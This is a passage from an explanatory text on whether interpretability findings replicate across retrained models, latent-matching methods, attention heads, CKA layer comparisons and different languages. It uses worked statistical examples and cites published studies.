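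A more relevant test repeated the search for each circuit on different image collections. Certified circuits mostly overlapped more than ordinary ones, though the results on ImageNet-O varied widely for both. This test also used the same network throughout. The seeds played no part in training it, so the 0.973 does not show whether a second training run would produce a similar circuit.

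## Repeating the study on retrained and different models

Training a network twice on the same data, with only the random seed changed, produces two networks with different weights and usually almost the same accuracy. The seed sets the starting values of new weights, the order of the training examples, and which neurons dropout randomly disables at each training step.

Researchers can check which words drive a particular classifier without training another one. But if they claim that those words drive classifiers of web registers in general, the finding has to hold when the model is retrained, because the claim is about a population of networks and a single training run is a sample of one.

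Runs are easy to compare when the units exist outside the network, as words do. Latents and attention heads exist only inside one dictionary or network, so a researcher first has to decide which unit in the second run, if any, corresponds to each unit in the first.

### Words in retrained classifiers

In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (2022), a fuller version of the web-register study, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues show how much a word list can depend on the run. In each of the 100 rounds, they trained on a random two thirds of the texts and explained the predictions on the remaining third. They kept the words selected in more than 70 per cent of the rounds, up from 60 per cent in the earlier version.

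Before this filter, the ten highest-scoring words for informational descriptions included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "colin". "Colin" was selected in three rounds and the other nine words in one round each. The highest-ranked word to pass the filter was "abstract", which ranked 45th and was selected in 98 per cent of rounds. To collect 100 stable words per class, the team had to go down to rank 22,940 on average and 67,859 in the worst class.

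Ranking by the mean favours rarely scored words, which explains part of this, but the classifiers must also have disagreed. Even a word that occurs in only one text should be in the explained third in about 33 of the 100 rounds. In all but one of those rounds, the classifier either failed to assign the text to the class or gave at least twenty other words higher scores. In the remaining round, the word scored at least 0.79. The squared token scores in a text sum to 1, so this word accounted for over 60 per cent of the total.

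As before, the training texts and the starting weights changed together. Ten data splits with ten seeds each would also take 100 trainings, but differences within a split would come from the seed alone. A comparison with linear support vector machines (SVMs), trained on the same splits, gives a rough hint of how much instability comes from the data. The top 100 stable words had an average selection frequency of 92 per cent for the SVMs and 74 per cent for XLM-R. A linear SVM has essentially one solution for each training set, so its instability comes from the data. However, the SVM list included the 1,000 best words per class in each round, which may have made it easier for a word to be selected repeatedly.

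Some classifiers were also much better than others. For spoken texts, the class with no stable words, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) was 26, with a standard deviation of 23. Classifiers that differ this much in how well they recognise a class are unlikely to agree on its keywords.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, removed both complications. They trained the French model CamemBERT 200 times on the same 8,000 press articles to tell news from opinion, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent, so they also separately analysed the 100 models closest in accuracy, which scored between 95.0 and 95.7 per cent. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network to divide it among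 the words.

For two short news texts, the correlation between the models' explanations was 0.13 and 0.38 among these 100 models. Among all 200 it was 0.15 and 0.39, so differences in accuracy don't explain the disagreement. On a text about a parliamentary motion, two models gave most weight to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third emphasised nouns such as "parties" and "government". A researcher who had only one of these models could have concluded that it recognises news by style or by subject, depending on the seed.

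Averaging explanations over runs makes them more reproducible. If two single runs correlate at ρ, the averages of two separate sets of R runs should correlate at about

Rρ / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.13, this gives 0.60 for ten runs and 0.88 for fifty. But the average explanation may not describe any individual classifier, just as averaging over mixed prompts can produce a circuit that the model never uses as a whole.

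### Measuring agreement between runs

One candidate measure is the signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the variance, across words, of the average explanation. The noise is each word's variance across runs, averaged over the words. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, show with small constructed cases that this ratio can miss serious disagreement. Here is another such case, with two pairs of runs on a four-word text:

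| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, first run | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Pair A, second run | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pair B, first run | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pair B, second run | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Both pairs have the average explanation 3, 1, 3, 1, and every word has a variance of 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 in both. Yet the runs in pair A rank the words identically, with a correlation of 1, while those in pair B have a correlation of 0. The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't show this difference, but correlation also has a weakness. It is 1 in pair A even though the first run gives every word two points more than the second.

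The three researchers prefer to correlate each run with the average of the others, which is quicker than comparing all pairs. The run itself has to be left out of the average. In pair B, the two runs are unrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.71 with an average that includes it.

Correlations with an average are also higher than correlations between single runs. If all pairs of runs correlate at ρ, a run's correlation with the average of many others approaches √ρ. A correlation of 0.7 with the average therefore corresponds to about 0.49 between two runs, and the correlation of 0.13 between runs in the French news study would become about 0.36 with the average.

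Using this measure, the three researchers found much more stable explanations when they trained only CamemBERT's final classification layers. On a 51-word text, the top seven words from 100 such models included only ten different words. When they trained the whole model, most of the words in the text were in the top seven for at least one seed.

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, then asked which tasks give stable explanations. For each of several datasets, they trained 200 models and compared 100 with similar accuracy. In the simplest task, one class of ten-word sentences contained the name "John" and the other contained "James". The explanations were almost identical across seeds, and slightly less similar when the words in each sentence were shuffled. In a second task, "John" marked one class and a random word replaced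 "James" in the other. Correlations with the average explanation stayed high for the "John" class but fell to around 0.7 for the other, although the models still classified every sentence correctly.

The word list for the second class may be less reproducible because that class is defined by a missing word, so a method that scores the words in a text has nothing to highlight. One classifier can therefore give a reproducible word list for one class and a much less reproducible list for the other. Loncour and colleagues also found that stability differed between French news articles and English abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics. They suggest this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but the two tasks also differed in language, text length and model.

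### Matching latents

The latents of a sparse autoencoder have no fixed order. Shuffling them leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged, but latent 512 will now respond to something else. To compare two autoencoders, researchers usually match latents by the cosine similarity of their directions a and b,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

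They also need a rule for choosing partners. Suppose the first autoencoder has latents a₁ and a₂, the second has b₁ and b₂, and the similarities are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| a₂ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If each latent is matched to its nearest neighbour, a₁ and a₂ are both matched to b₁, and both count as shared at a cut-off of 0.7. A one-to-one assignment instead maximises total similarity. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total of 1.2, while the alternative gives 1.0, so a₂ is paired with b₂ at a similarity of 0.3 and only a₁ counts as shared. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying every possibility.

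Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used this algorithm to match latents by their encoder directions, which determine when each latent activates, and separately by their decoder directions, which each latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, shared 42 per cent of their latents. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

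Each comparison used the same language model, so the disagreement comes from the tool that researchers use to study the model. Retraining the model as well would probably increase the disagreement.

With nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one. The average overlap was 42 per cent, and if every latent had an independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in each other run, only 1.3 per cent would be missing from all eight other runs (0.58⁸). Some latents therefore recur much more reliably than others, and the average describes few of them well.

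A latent with a convincing label may not recur in another training run. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the description identified the latent's active examples. However, the latent's similarity to its partner in the second autoencoder was only 0.10. On average, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions, but many that appeared only once also scored well.

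Overlap fell with more latents or more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active on each token. Autoencoders with older designs, which penalise the total activation instead, overlapped more. Earlier studies had found over 90 per cent of latents shared in GPT-2, but they used these older designs and fewer latents.

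The definition of a match can even determine whether a change to the training seems to help. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. They trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits with three seeds, using standard settings, and reported agreement in several ways:

| Measure of agreement | Without penalty | With penalty |
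|---|---|---|
| Nearest decoder direction has a cosine above 0.7 | 48% | 43% |
| Encoder and decoder both match, all latents | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| Encoder and decoder both match, live latents only | 1.7% | 22.5% |

The penalty slightly reduces agreement on the first measure and increases it at least sevenfold on the others.

The last row also excludes latents that died during training. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the strictly shared portion of live latents from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But in the setting with 40 active latents per token, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less sharply than the percentage, from fewer than 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn similar latents, but they didn't test this.

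### Different latents in the same subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how reliably each individual latent recurs. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and changed only the starting weights. For each latent in one of them, they calculated

p̂ = (number of other runs containing a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

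Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if p̂ was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 52 per cent of latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable, with an average p̂ of about 0.75. These figures aren't comparable with the much lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, because the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Allowing several latents to share a partner made little difference, since a one-to-one assignment produced nearly the same matches, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

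A researcher with few runs can't reliably tell these groups apart. For example, a latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.75 has a 24 per cent chance of appearing in every one of five further runs, which would make it look perfectly stable.

Unstable latents mattered less to the model. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To allow for this, the team removed four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. A study that reports only broad, frequently active latents is therefore more likely to replicate than one that reports a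 latent for a rare fragment of a word.

When a latent fails to reappear, the second autoencoder may still represent the same information with different directions. Suppose one run learns three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3

Each direction's highest cosine with any direction in the other run is 2/3, so with a cut-off of 0.7 the two runs share no latents. But both sets of directions are perpendicular axes for the same three-dimensional space, so they can describe the same points.

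Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. The unstable latents' directions were concentrated in fewer dimensions, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65 per cent of the full space, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable latents. The main directions from one run also accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did.

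Some of this agreement would occur by chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and a random subspace with 60 per cent of those dimensions captures, on average, 60 per cent of any vector's squared length. High overlap between two subspaces this large is informative only when compared with that baseline.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a simulation to show that the proposed mechanism can produce unstable latents. They generated data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 directions outside the plane in nearly every run, but the latents associated with the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team acknowledges that this doesn't prove all unstable latents in real models arise the same way.

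They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, as a null baseline. Very few latents were stable across seeds, yet automatically generated descriptions could still score well. Recurrence across seeds distinguished the trained model from the random one, but description scores alone would not have done so reliably.

More training reduced the share of unstable latents, which levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. In an older autoencoder design, almost no latents were unstable and 81 per cent were stable, but its reconstructions explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main TopK design. To reduce instability, the team collected latents from several runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations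 nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. The method requires several training runs, but it gives researchers a list of latents that they have reason to expect in the next run.

### Attention heads and different architectures

Whether a finding about attention heads replicates can also depend on the level of comparison. Suppose a researcher trains a six-layer network three times and looks in each run for the head that attends most strongly to the preceding word. She finds it at layer 3, head 1 in the first run, layer 3, head 4 in the second, and layer 4, head 2 in the third.

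| Claim | Runs in which it holds |
|---|---|
| The head is layer 3, head 1 | 1 of 3 |
| The head is in layer 3 | 2 of 3 |
| The head is in the middle third of the network | 3 of 3 |
| The network has such a head | 3 of 3 |

She should choose the level before she looks at the new runs, because otherwise she can keep broadening the claim until it holds. Broad claims are also easier to satisfy by chance. If the head's layer were random in each run, it would fall in the middle third in all three runs about 4 per cent of the time.

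Trott's finding that heads of this kind emerge at a consistent time but not in a consistent place combines two of these levels. To measure timing, he took the strongest attention to the preceding word among all heads in each network at 16 points in training. He didn't have to match heads across runs, because it didn't matter which head produced the maximum. To compare positions, he had to locate the strong heads. In the smallest networks (14 million parameters), they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

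The curves of strongest attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between model sizes. Any two curves that start low and end high will be strongly correlated, so the timing of the rise is better evidence. In all four sizes, the rise began between roughly 500 and 2,000 training steps. It began slightly earlier in larger models, which also reached higher peaks. When Trott measured attention to the preceding word relative to a head's attention to the current word, the results on timing held but those on position changed, so a head's position depends partly on how one defines the head.

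*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) matches heads from different seeds by comparing their attention scores on the same text. For a sentence of n tokens, each head produces an n × n table of how strongly each token attends to each other token. The rows and columns stand for the same tokens in every network, so the tables can be compared even though the networks use different internal coordinates. The result still depends on the text, because two heads that both attend to the preceding word in ordinary prose may behave differently on code.

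Comparing different architectures also requires common scales for depth and training progress. Layer 6 of a 12-layer network and layer 16 of a 32-layer network are both halfway through, so relative depth is a better measure than layer number. Likewise, the number of tokens processed is more comparable than the number of training steps. Trott's heads emerged after a thousand steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a model trained with smaller batches would need more steps to process as many.

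Connections between components can also serve as a criterion for whether two networks use the same mechanism. An induction circuit continues a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it. It consists of a head that attends to the preceding token and a later head that uses the result, and a researcher can look for this arrangement in a network of any size. But the components also have to do the same job in both networks. Trott considers this the only strictly necessary criterion, and he didn't test it for his own heads. He measured where they attend, which doesn't show that the model uses their output. Patching the heads in each network would test that directly.

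### Comparing whole layers

When individual units have no counterparts, researchers can compare whole layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers treat the same examples as similar to each other. Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of N examples and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for another layer. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

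CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr((XXᵀ)²) × tr((YYᵀ)²) )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. XXᵀ contains the similarity of every pair of examples in the first layer, so the layers can have different numbers of neurons. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change these similarities, which means that the two sets of axes in the earlier example would have a CKA of 1. According to Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, earlier work showed that CKA could detect the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds when several older measures could not.

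With few examples, however, CKA can be high for layers that have nothing in common. The diagonal of XXᵀ contains each example's similarity with itself, which is a sum of squares and therefore never negative. When neurons greatly outnumber examples, these diagonal values dominate both tables, and the tables look alike. For random, unrelated layers with P₁ and P₂ neurons, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues cite simplifies to

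CKA ≈ √( P₁/(P₁ + N + 1) × P₂/(P₂ + N + 1) )

For two unrelated layers with 4,096 neurons each, this gives:

| Examples | Expected CKA |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The bias is also larger for wider layers. With 1,000 examples, the expected CKA between two random layers is 0.43 if both have 768 neurons, but 0.59 if one of them has 4,096. A researcher who compares a small model with several larger ones could therefore conclude that it most resembles the widest.

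Murphy and colleagues showed this problem by comparing image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA hardly changed when they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. A corrected version fell to zero on shuffled and random data. When the recordings were matched to the right pictures, the corrected version found a small similarity for brain scans and none for recordings of the brain's magnetic fields. Shuffling the rows is easy and would reveal the same problem in a comparison of two language models.

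The correction sets the diagonals to zero. Write K and L for XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zero diagonals, and **1** for a column of ones. The corrected version replaces tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) with

[ tr(KL) − 2 × **1**ᵀKL**1** / (N − 2) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) ] / (N(N − 3))

and does the same for the two terms in the denominator. The result can be slightly negative when the true similarity is zero.

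This version has a bias of its own if the researcher samples only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates similarity by a factor of about

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) × (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) )

Here Q is the number of sampled neurons, and γ is the layer's effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along its principal directions. With γ = 300 and 200 neurons sampled from each, two identical representations would score 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues offer a further correction, mainly for brain recordings, which capture only a fraction of the neurons. In an artificial network, one can usually avoid the problem by using every neuron in the layer.

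Two layers can have a high CKA and a low overlap between latents, because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. A latent that is active on 0.2 per cent of tokens contributes very little to CKA, so two layers with a CKA near 1 can still differ in the rare latent that a researcher wants to report.

### How many runs and how many examples

Suppose a unit does have a counterpart in every run, and a researcher wants its average score over a population of runs and examples. Write the score in run r on example i as

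s(r, i) = μ + a(r) + b(i) + e(r, i)

Here μ is the average, a(r) is how much run r raises or lowers the unit's score in general, b(i) is the same for example i, and e(r, i) is whatever is specific to that run on that example. Their variances are σ_a², σ_b² and σ_e². If the researcher scores the same n examples in each of R runs, the average of a(r) has variance σ_a²/R. Each b(i) occurs in every run, so only more examples can reduce its contribution, which is σ_b²/n. The last term takes a new value each time and contributes σ_e²/(Rn). The variance of the overall mean is therefore

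σ_a²/R + σ_b²/n + σ_e²/(Rn)

Take a run variance of 0.04, an example variance of 1, and σ_e² = 0:

| Runs | Examples | Variance from runs | Variance from examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

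The first five rows all use 1,000 scores. Although runs vary much less than examples, one run on 1,000 examples has the largest standard error of the five. Adding examples can't bring the standard error of a single run below 0.20. A researcher who calculated the error bar from the examples alone would report 0.03, less than a sixth of the true value.

For a fixed total of T scores, the best number of runs is √(T × σ_a²/σ_b²), or about six here. Training a model usually takes far more compute than scoring examples, so it makes sense to score as many examples as possible on every available model, as in the last row.

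Using different examples in each run would reduce the example term to σ_b²/(Rn). With five runs of 200 examples each, the standard error would fall from 0.11 to 0.09. But shared examples make the run variance easier to measure, because each b(i) cancels out of the difference between two runs and the variance of the R run averages estimates σ_a² + σ_e²/n directly.

The low correlations on single texts in the French news results could come from σ_a² or σ_e². If one run gives punctuation more weight in every text, that difference belongs to a(r), and averaging over texts doesn't remove it. If the differences between runs vary from text to text, they belong to e(r, i). Even with σ_e² = 1, this term adds only 0.001 to the variance of one run's mean over 1,000 texts. Bogaert and colleagues report correlations for just two texts, so their results don't show how much a dataset-level average would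 change.

*The MultiBERTs* (2021), which accompanied a set of BERT models pre-trained with different seeds, offers a practical way to include both kinds of uncertainty. Its Multi-Bootstrap was designed for comparing model performance, but the same steps work for a table of one unit's scores, with a row for each run and a column for each example:

1. Draw R runs with replacement.
2. Draw n examples with replacement, and use the same ones for all the drawn runs.
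3. Average the scores over the drawn runs and examples.
4. Repeat this many times and take the spread of the averages as the uncertainty.

If the finding is a list, the researcher can apply the selection rule in step 3 and count how often each unit is selected.

Estimates from only a few runs are still rough. Resampling five runs underestimates the variance between runs by a fifth on average. If run effects are normally distributed, the true standard deviation between runs could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value estimated from five runs.

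For latents, this procedure only works after matching them across runs, and matching can make the results look too stable. If a latent has a counterpart in six of ten runs, its average score covers only those six. Its absence from the other four is also variation between runs, so a study should report the latent's recurrence rate alongside its average score.

The runs must also vary everything that the claim covers. All the classifiers in the word studies started from a single pre-trained model, so their results apply only to classifiers trained from that model. Suppose the variance is 0.03 between pre-trained models and 0.01 between classifiers trained from the same one. If we ignore variance from the examples, 25 classifiers from one pre-trained model give a standard error of 0.17 for a claim about pre-trained models in general, while five classifiers from each of five pre-trained models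 give 0.08.

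## Repeating the study in other languages

A multilingual model uses one set of weights for many languages, so neuron 500 in layer 10 is the same neuron whether the text is Turkish or English. A researcher who repeats an English study in Turkish therefore needs new examples, but doesn't have to match units between two models, as she would after retraining. If the result differs, the model may use another mechanism for Turkish, or the Turkish examples may differ from the English ones in length, subject, quality or difficulty.

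### What else changes with the language

Tokenisers split text into more tokens in some languages than in others. If a sentence has 20 tokens in English and 50 in Turkish, and each token has an attribution of 0.02, the attributions sum to 0.4 in English and 1.0 in Turkish.

Token counts can distort even a standard measure like perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports perplexity on translations of the same sentences. OPT-6.7B, trained mostly on English, had a perplexity of 28.0 in English and 2.9 in Russian. The model is very unlikely to be better at Russian. Its tokeniser probably splits Russian words into small fragments, many of which are easy to guess from the one before.

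Holmström and colleagues sampled 10,000 tokens per language for their token-level measures. This gives each language the same number of scores but not the same amount of text. At the sentence lengths given above, 10,000 tokens would cover 500 English sentences but only 200 Turkish ones.

The source of the examples often changes too. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to emotion in speech, using one collection of recordings for each of twelve languages. The English clips come from podcasts, while the Italian ones come from people simulating emotions. Any difference between the English and Italian results could therefore come from the difference between natural and acted speech rather than from the language. The team found that similarity between languages' activation patterns followed the type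 of recording at least as closely as language family.

Accuracy also varies by language. One of their models, Audio Flamingo 3, named the right emotion for 48 per cent of Bengali clips and 25 per cent of Polish ones, averaged over five emotions, where chance accuracy is 20 per cent. Zhao and colleagues identified neurons using only the clips that a model got right. If a model either recognises the emotion or picks one of the five at random, guesses would make up 27 per cent of the correct answers in Bengali and 76 per cent in Polish. The errors weren't random, however. The model got 97 per cent of neutral Polish clips right but only 3 to 11 per cent for each of the other emotions, so it was probably answering "neutral" by default.

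### What parallel texts control

Parallel texts are translations of the same sentences, so they keep the subject matter and the number of sentences fixed. Zaman and Belinkov used them to compare attribution scores across languages. Parallel texts don't equalise token counts, script or the model's accuracy. They also don't show how a model handles text originally written in the second language, which may differ in style from a translation.

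Translation quality can also vary between languages. For *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), a language model reworded 300 English sentences and translated the results into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers accepted 96 per cent of the English rewordings without changes, 91 per cent of the Russian ones and 71 per cent of the Serbian ones. Most corrections affected one to three words. Without them, the Serbian results would have reflected small language errors as well as the rewording.

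Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne could therefore change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning the same. The study ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and recorded which sparse-autoencoder latents were active at the last token. These are the average Jaccard indices over all 62 layers:

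| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

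Each autoencoder has 16,384 latents, of which 10 to 20 are active on a typical token. Two random picks of 15 latents would almost never share any, so the 0.13 in the last row probably comes from latents that are active at the end of many different sentences. This makes 0.13 a much more informative baseline for the 0.39 than chance. Token counts don't seem to explain the effect of script, since the overlap between the two Serbian versions was almost uncorrelated with the difference in their token counts.

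Karne then tested the automatic labels of individual latents. The test included latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence and had a label describing content, such as "political leaders". If such a latent really tracks that content, it should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often it was not:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
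|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian is about four times the rate for English. Part of this gap may come from how the latents were selected. To enter the test, a latent had to be active on an English and a Russian version of a sentence, which favours other English and Russian versions of the same sentence. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Selecting latents on Serbian sentences and then testing them in English would show how much of the gap remains.

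The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is more reliable, because neither version influenced the selection. At layer 16, the miss rates are nearly equal. At layer 53, the rate for Cyrillic is 1.35 times the rate for Latin (95 per cent interval 1.23 to 1.48). Karne suggests that the training data contained less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script, which fits the order of the columns, but the study didn't test this directly.

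The misses are limited evidence about the labels for two reasons. The filter checked that a label described content, but not that it fitted the sentence. When Karne put the discarded latents back, the miss rates hardly changed, so the misses seem to be a property of the latents rather than of the labelling. Some latents may also have been active earlier in the sentence, since the test looked only at the last token. Even so, a researcher who reads "political leaders" on a latent cannot tell from the label that the latent may stay inactive on Serbian text about them.

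### Pooling across languages

Suppose a researcher measures an attention head's effect on 900 sentences in one language and 50 in each of two others. The average effect is 0.50 in the first language and −0.10 in both of the others. Pooling all the sentences gives

(900 × 0.50 + 50 × (−0.10) + 50 × (−0.10)) / 1,000 = 0.44

while giving each language equal weight gives

(0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10) / 3 = 0.10

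Both averages are positive, although the effect is negative in two of the three languages.

The pooled mean suits a claim about a population in which 90 per cent of sentences are in the first language, such as the messages that one company's chatbot receives. It is poor evidence that the head helps "across languages". The equal-language mean is better evidence for that, but it is less precise because it depends heavily on the small samples. If scores within a language have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.016 for the pooled mean and 0.034 for the equal-language mean. The negative effect in each small language is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so its sign is uncertain. A table of the mean, sample size and standard error for each language would show both the differences between languages and the uncertainty in each estimate.

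A claim about languages outside the study is even weaker. The three means have a standard deviation of 0.35, so if the languages were a random sample, the equal-language mean would have a standard error of 0.20. More sentences in the same three languages would barely reduce the standard error. Studies with only a few training runs have the same problem, although researchers can at least draw seeds at random.

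Zhao and colleagues compare several ways to combine scores from different languages. Leaving out their rescaling step, the head above would score as follows:

| Rule | Score | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 0.44 | units with a strong effect where most of the data is |
| Mean over languages | 0.10 | units with a strong effect in an average language |
| Mean minus 0.3 standard deviations | 0.02 | units that also vary little between languages |
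| Lowest language | −0.10 | units that work in every language |

The third rule subtracts λ times the standard deviation, with λ = 0.3 in the main experiments. If effects are normally distributed over languages, about 62 per cent of languages have an effect above the resulting score. A larger λ favours units with more consistent effects, but it also penalises units whose scores vary only because some languages have little data.

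### Emotion neurons in audio models

The choice of rule matters because lists of emotion neurons from different languages share few neurons. Zhao and colleagues studied four audio-language models, which take speech as input and can answer in text. For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active on clips of each emotion. They assigned the neuron to the emotion with the highest rate and scored it by the difference between that rate and the second highest. They then selected the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for each emotion, separately in each of eight languages.

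The Jaccard index between two languages was mostly below 0.10, with a few pairs at 0.15 or 0.16. Rank correlations over all neurons were positive, mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in two of the models and up to about 0.6 in another. The overlap, which Zhao and colleagues describe as minimal, can still be far above chance. If two lists each contain a random share p of the neurons, their expected index is about p/(2 − p), which is 0.0025 when p is 0.005. An index of 0.10 is forty times as high and means that two lists of equal size share 18 per cent of their neurons.

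A low overlap at such a strict cut can also occur alongside a strong rank correlation. If two languages' scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.6, the Jaccard index of the top 0.5 per cent would be only about 0.08. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 0.01. These figures are illustrative, since real scores aren't normally distributed: a neuron scores zero for every emotion except its preferred one.

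An index of 0.10 between two languages is low only if two lists from the same language agree more closely. If separate halves of the English recordings also gave 0.10, the result would not suggest that language matters. The team found that effects levelled off after about 50 clips per emotion, but they were measuring the effects of intervening on the selected neurons. Different sets of neurons can have similar effects, so that test doesn't show how closely two lists from the same language would agree.

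To compare the rules for combining languages, the team switched off each set of neurons and measured how much more this reduced accuracy on the matching emotion than switching off neurons for other emotions did. Here is the difference in percentage points, averaged over all twelve languages, including four that played no part in choosing the neurons:

| Model | Best single language | Pool everything | Mean minus 0.3 SD | Lowest language |
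|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 13.7 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 7.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 | −0.6 |

The mean with a small penalty does best in every model, though for MiniCPM and Qwen it is barely ahead of the best single language. It beats pooling by between 0.6 and 1.8 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of equal weighting, because the rule also rescales the scores and subtracts the penalty. The team also chose the penalty of 0.3 after testing several values on the same twelve languages, which may make the rule look slightly better than it would on new ones.

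Requiring a neuron to work in every language was the worst of the three combined rules in all models but one. Under this rule, the language with the lowest score determines the result, and that language may simply have few correct answers and therefore noisy scores. For MiniCPM, the team had only 36 correctly recognised clips of fear in total, with none in Arabic or Polish.

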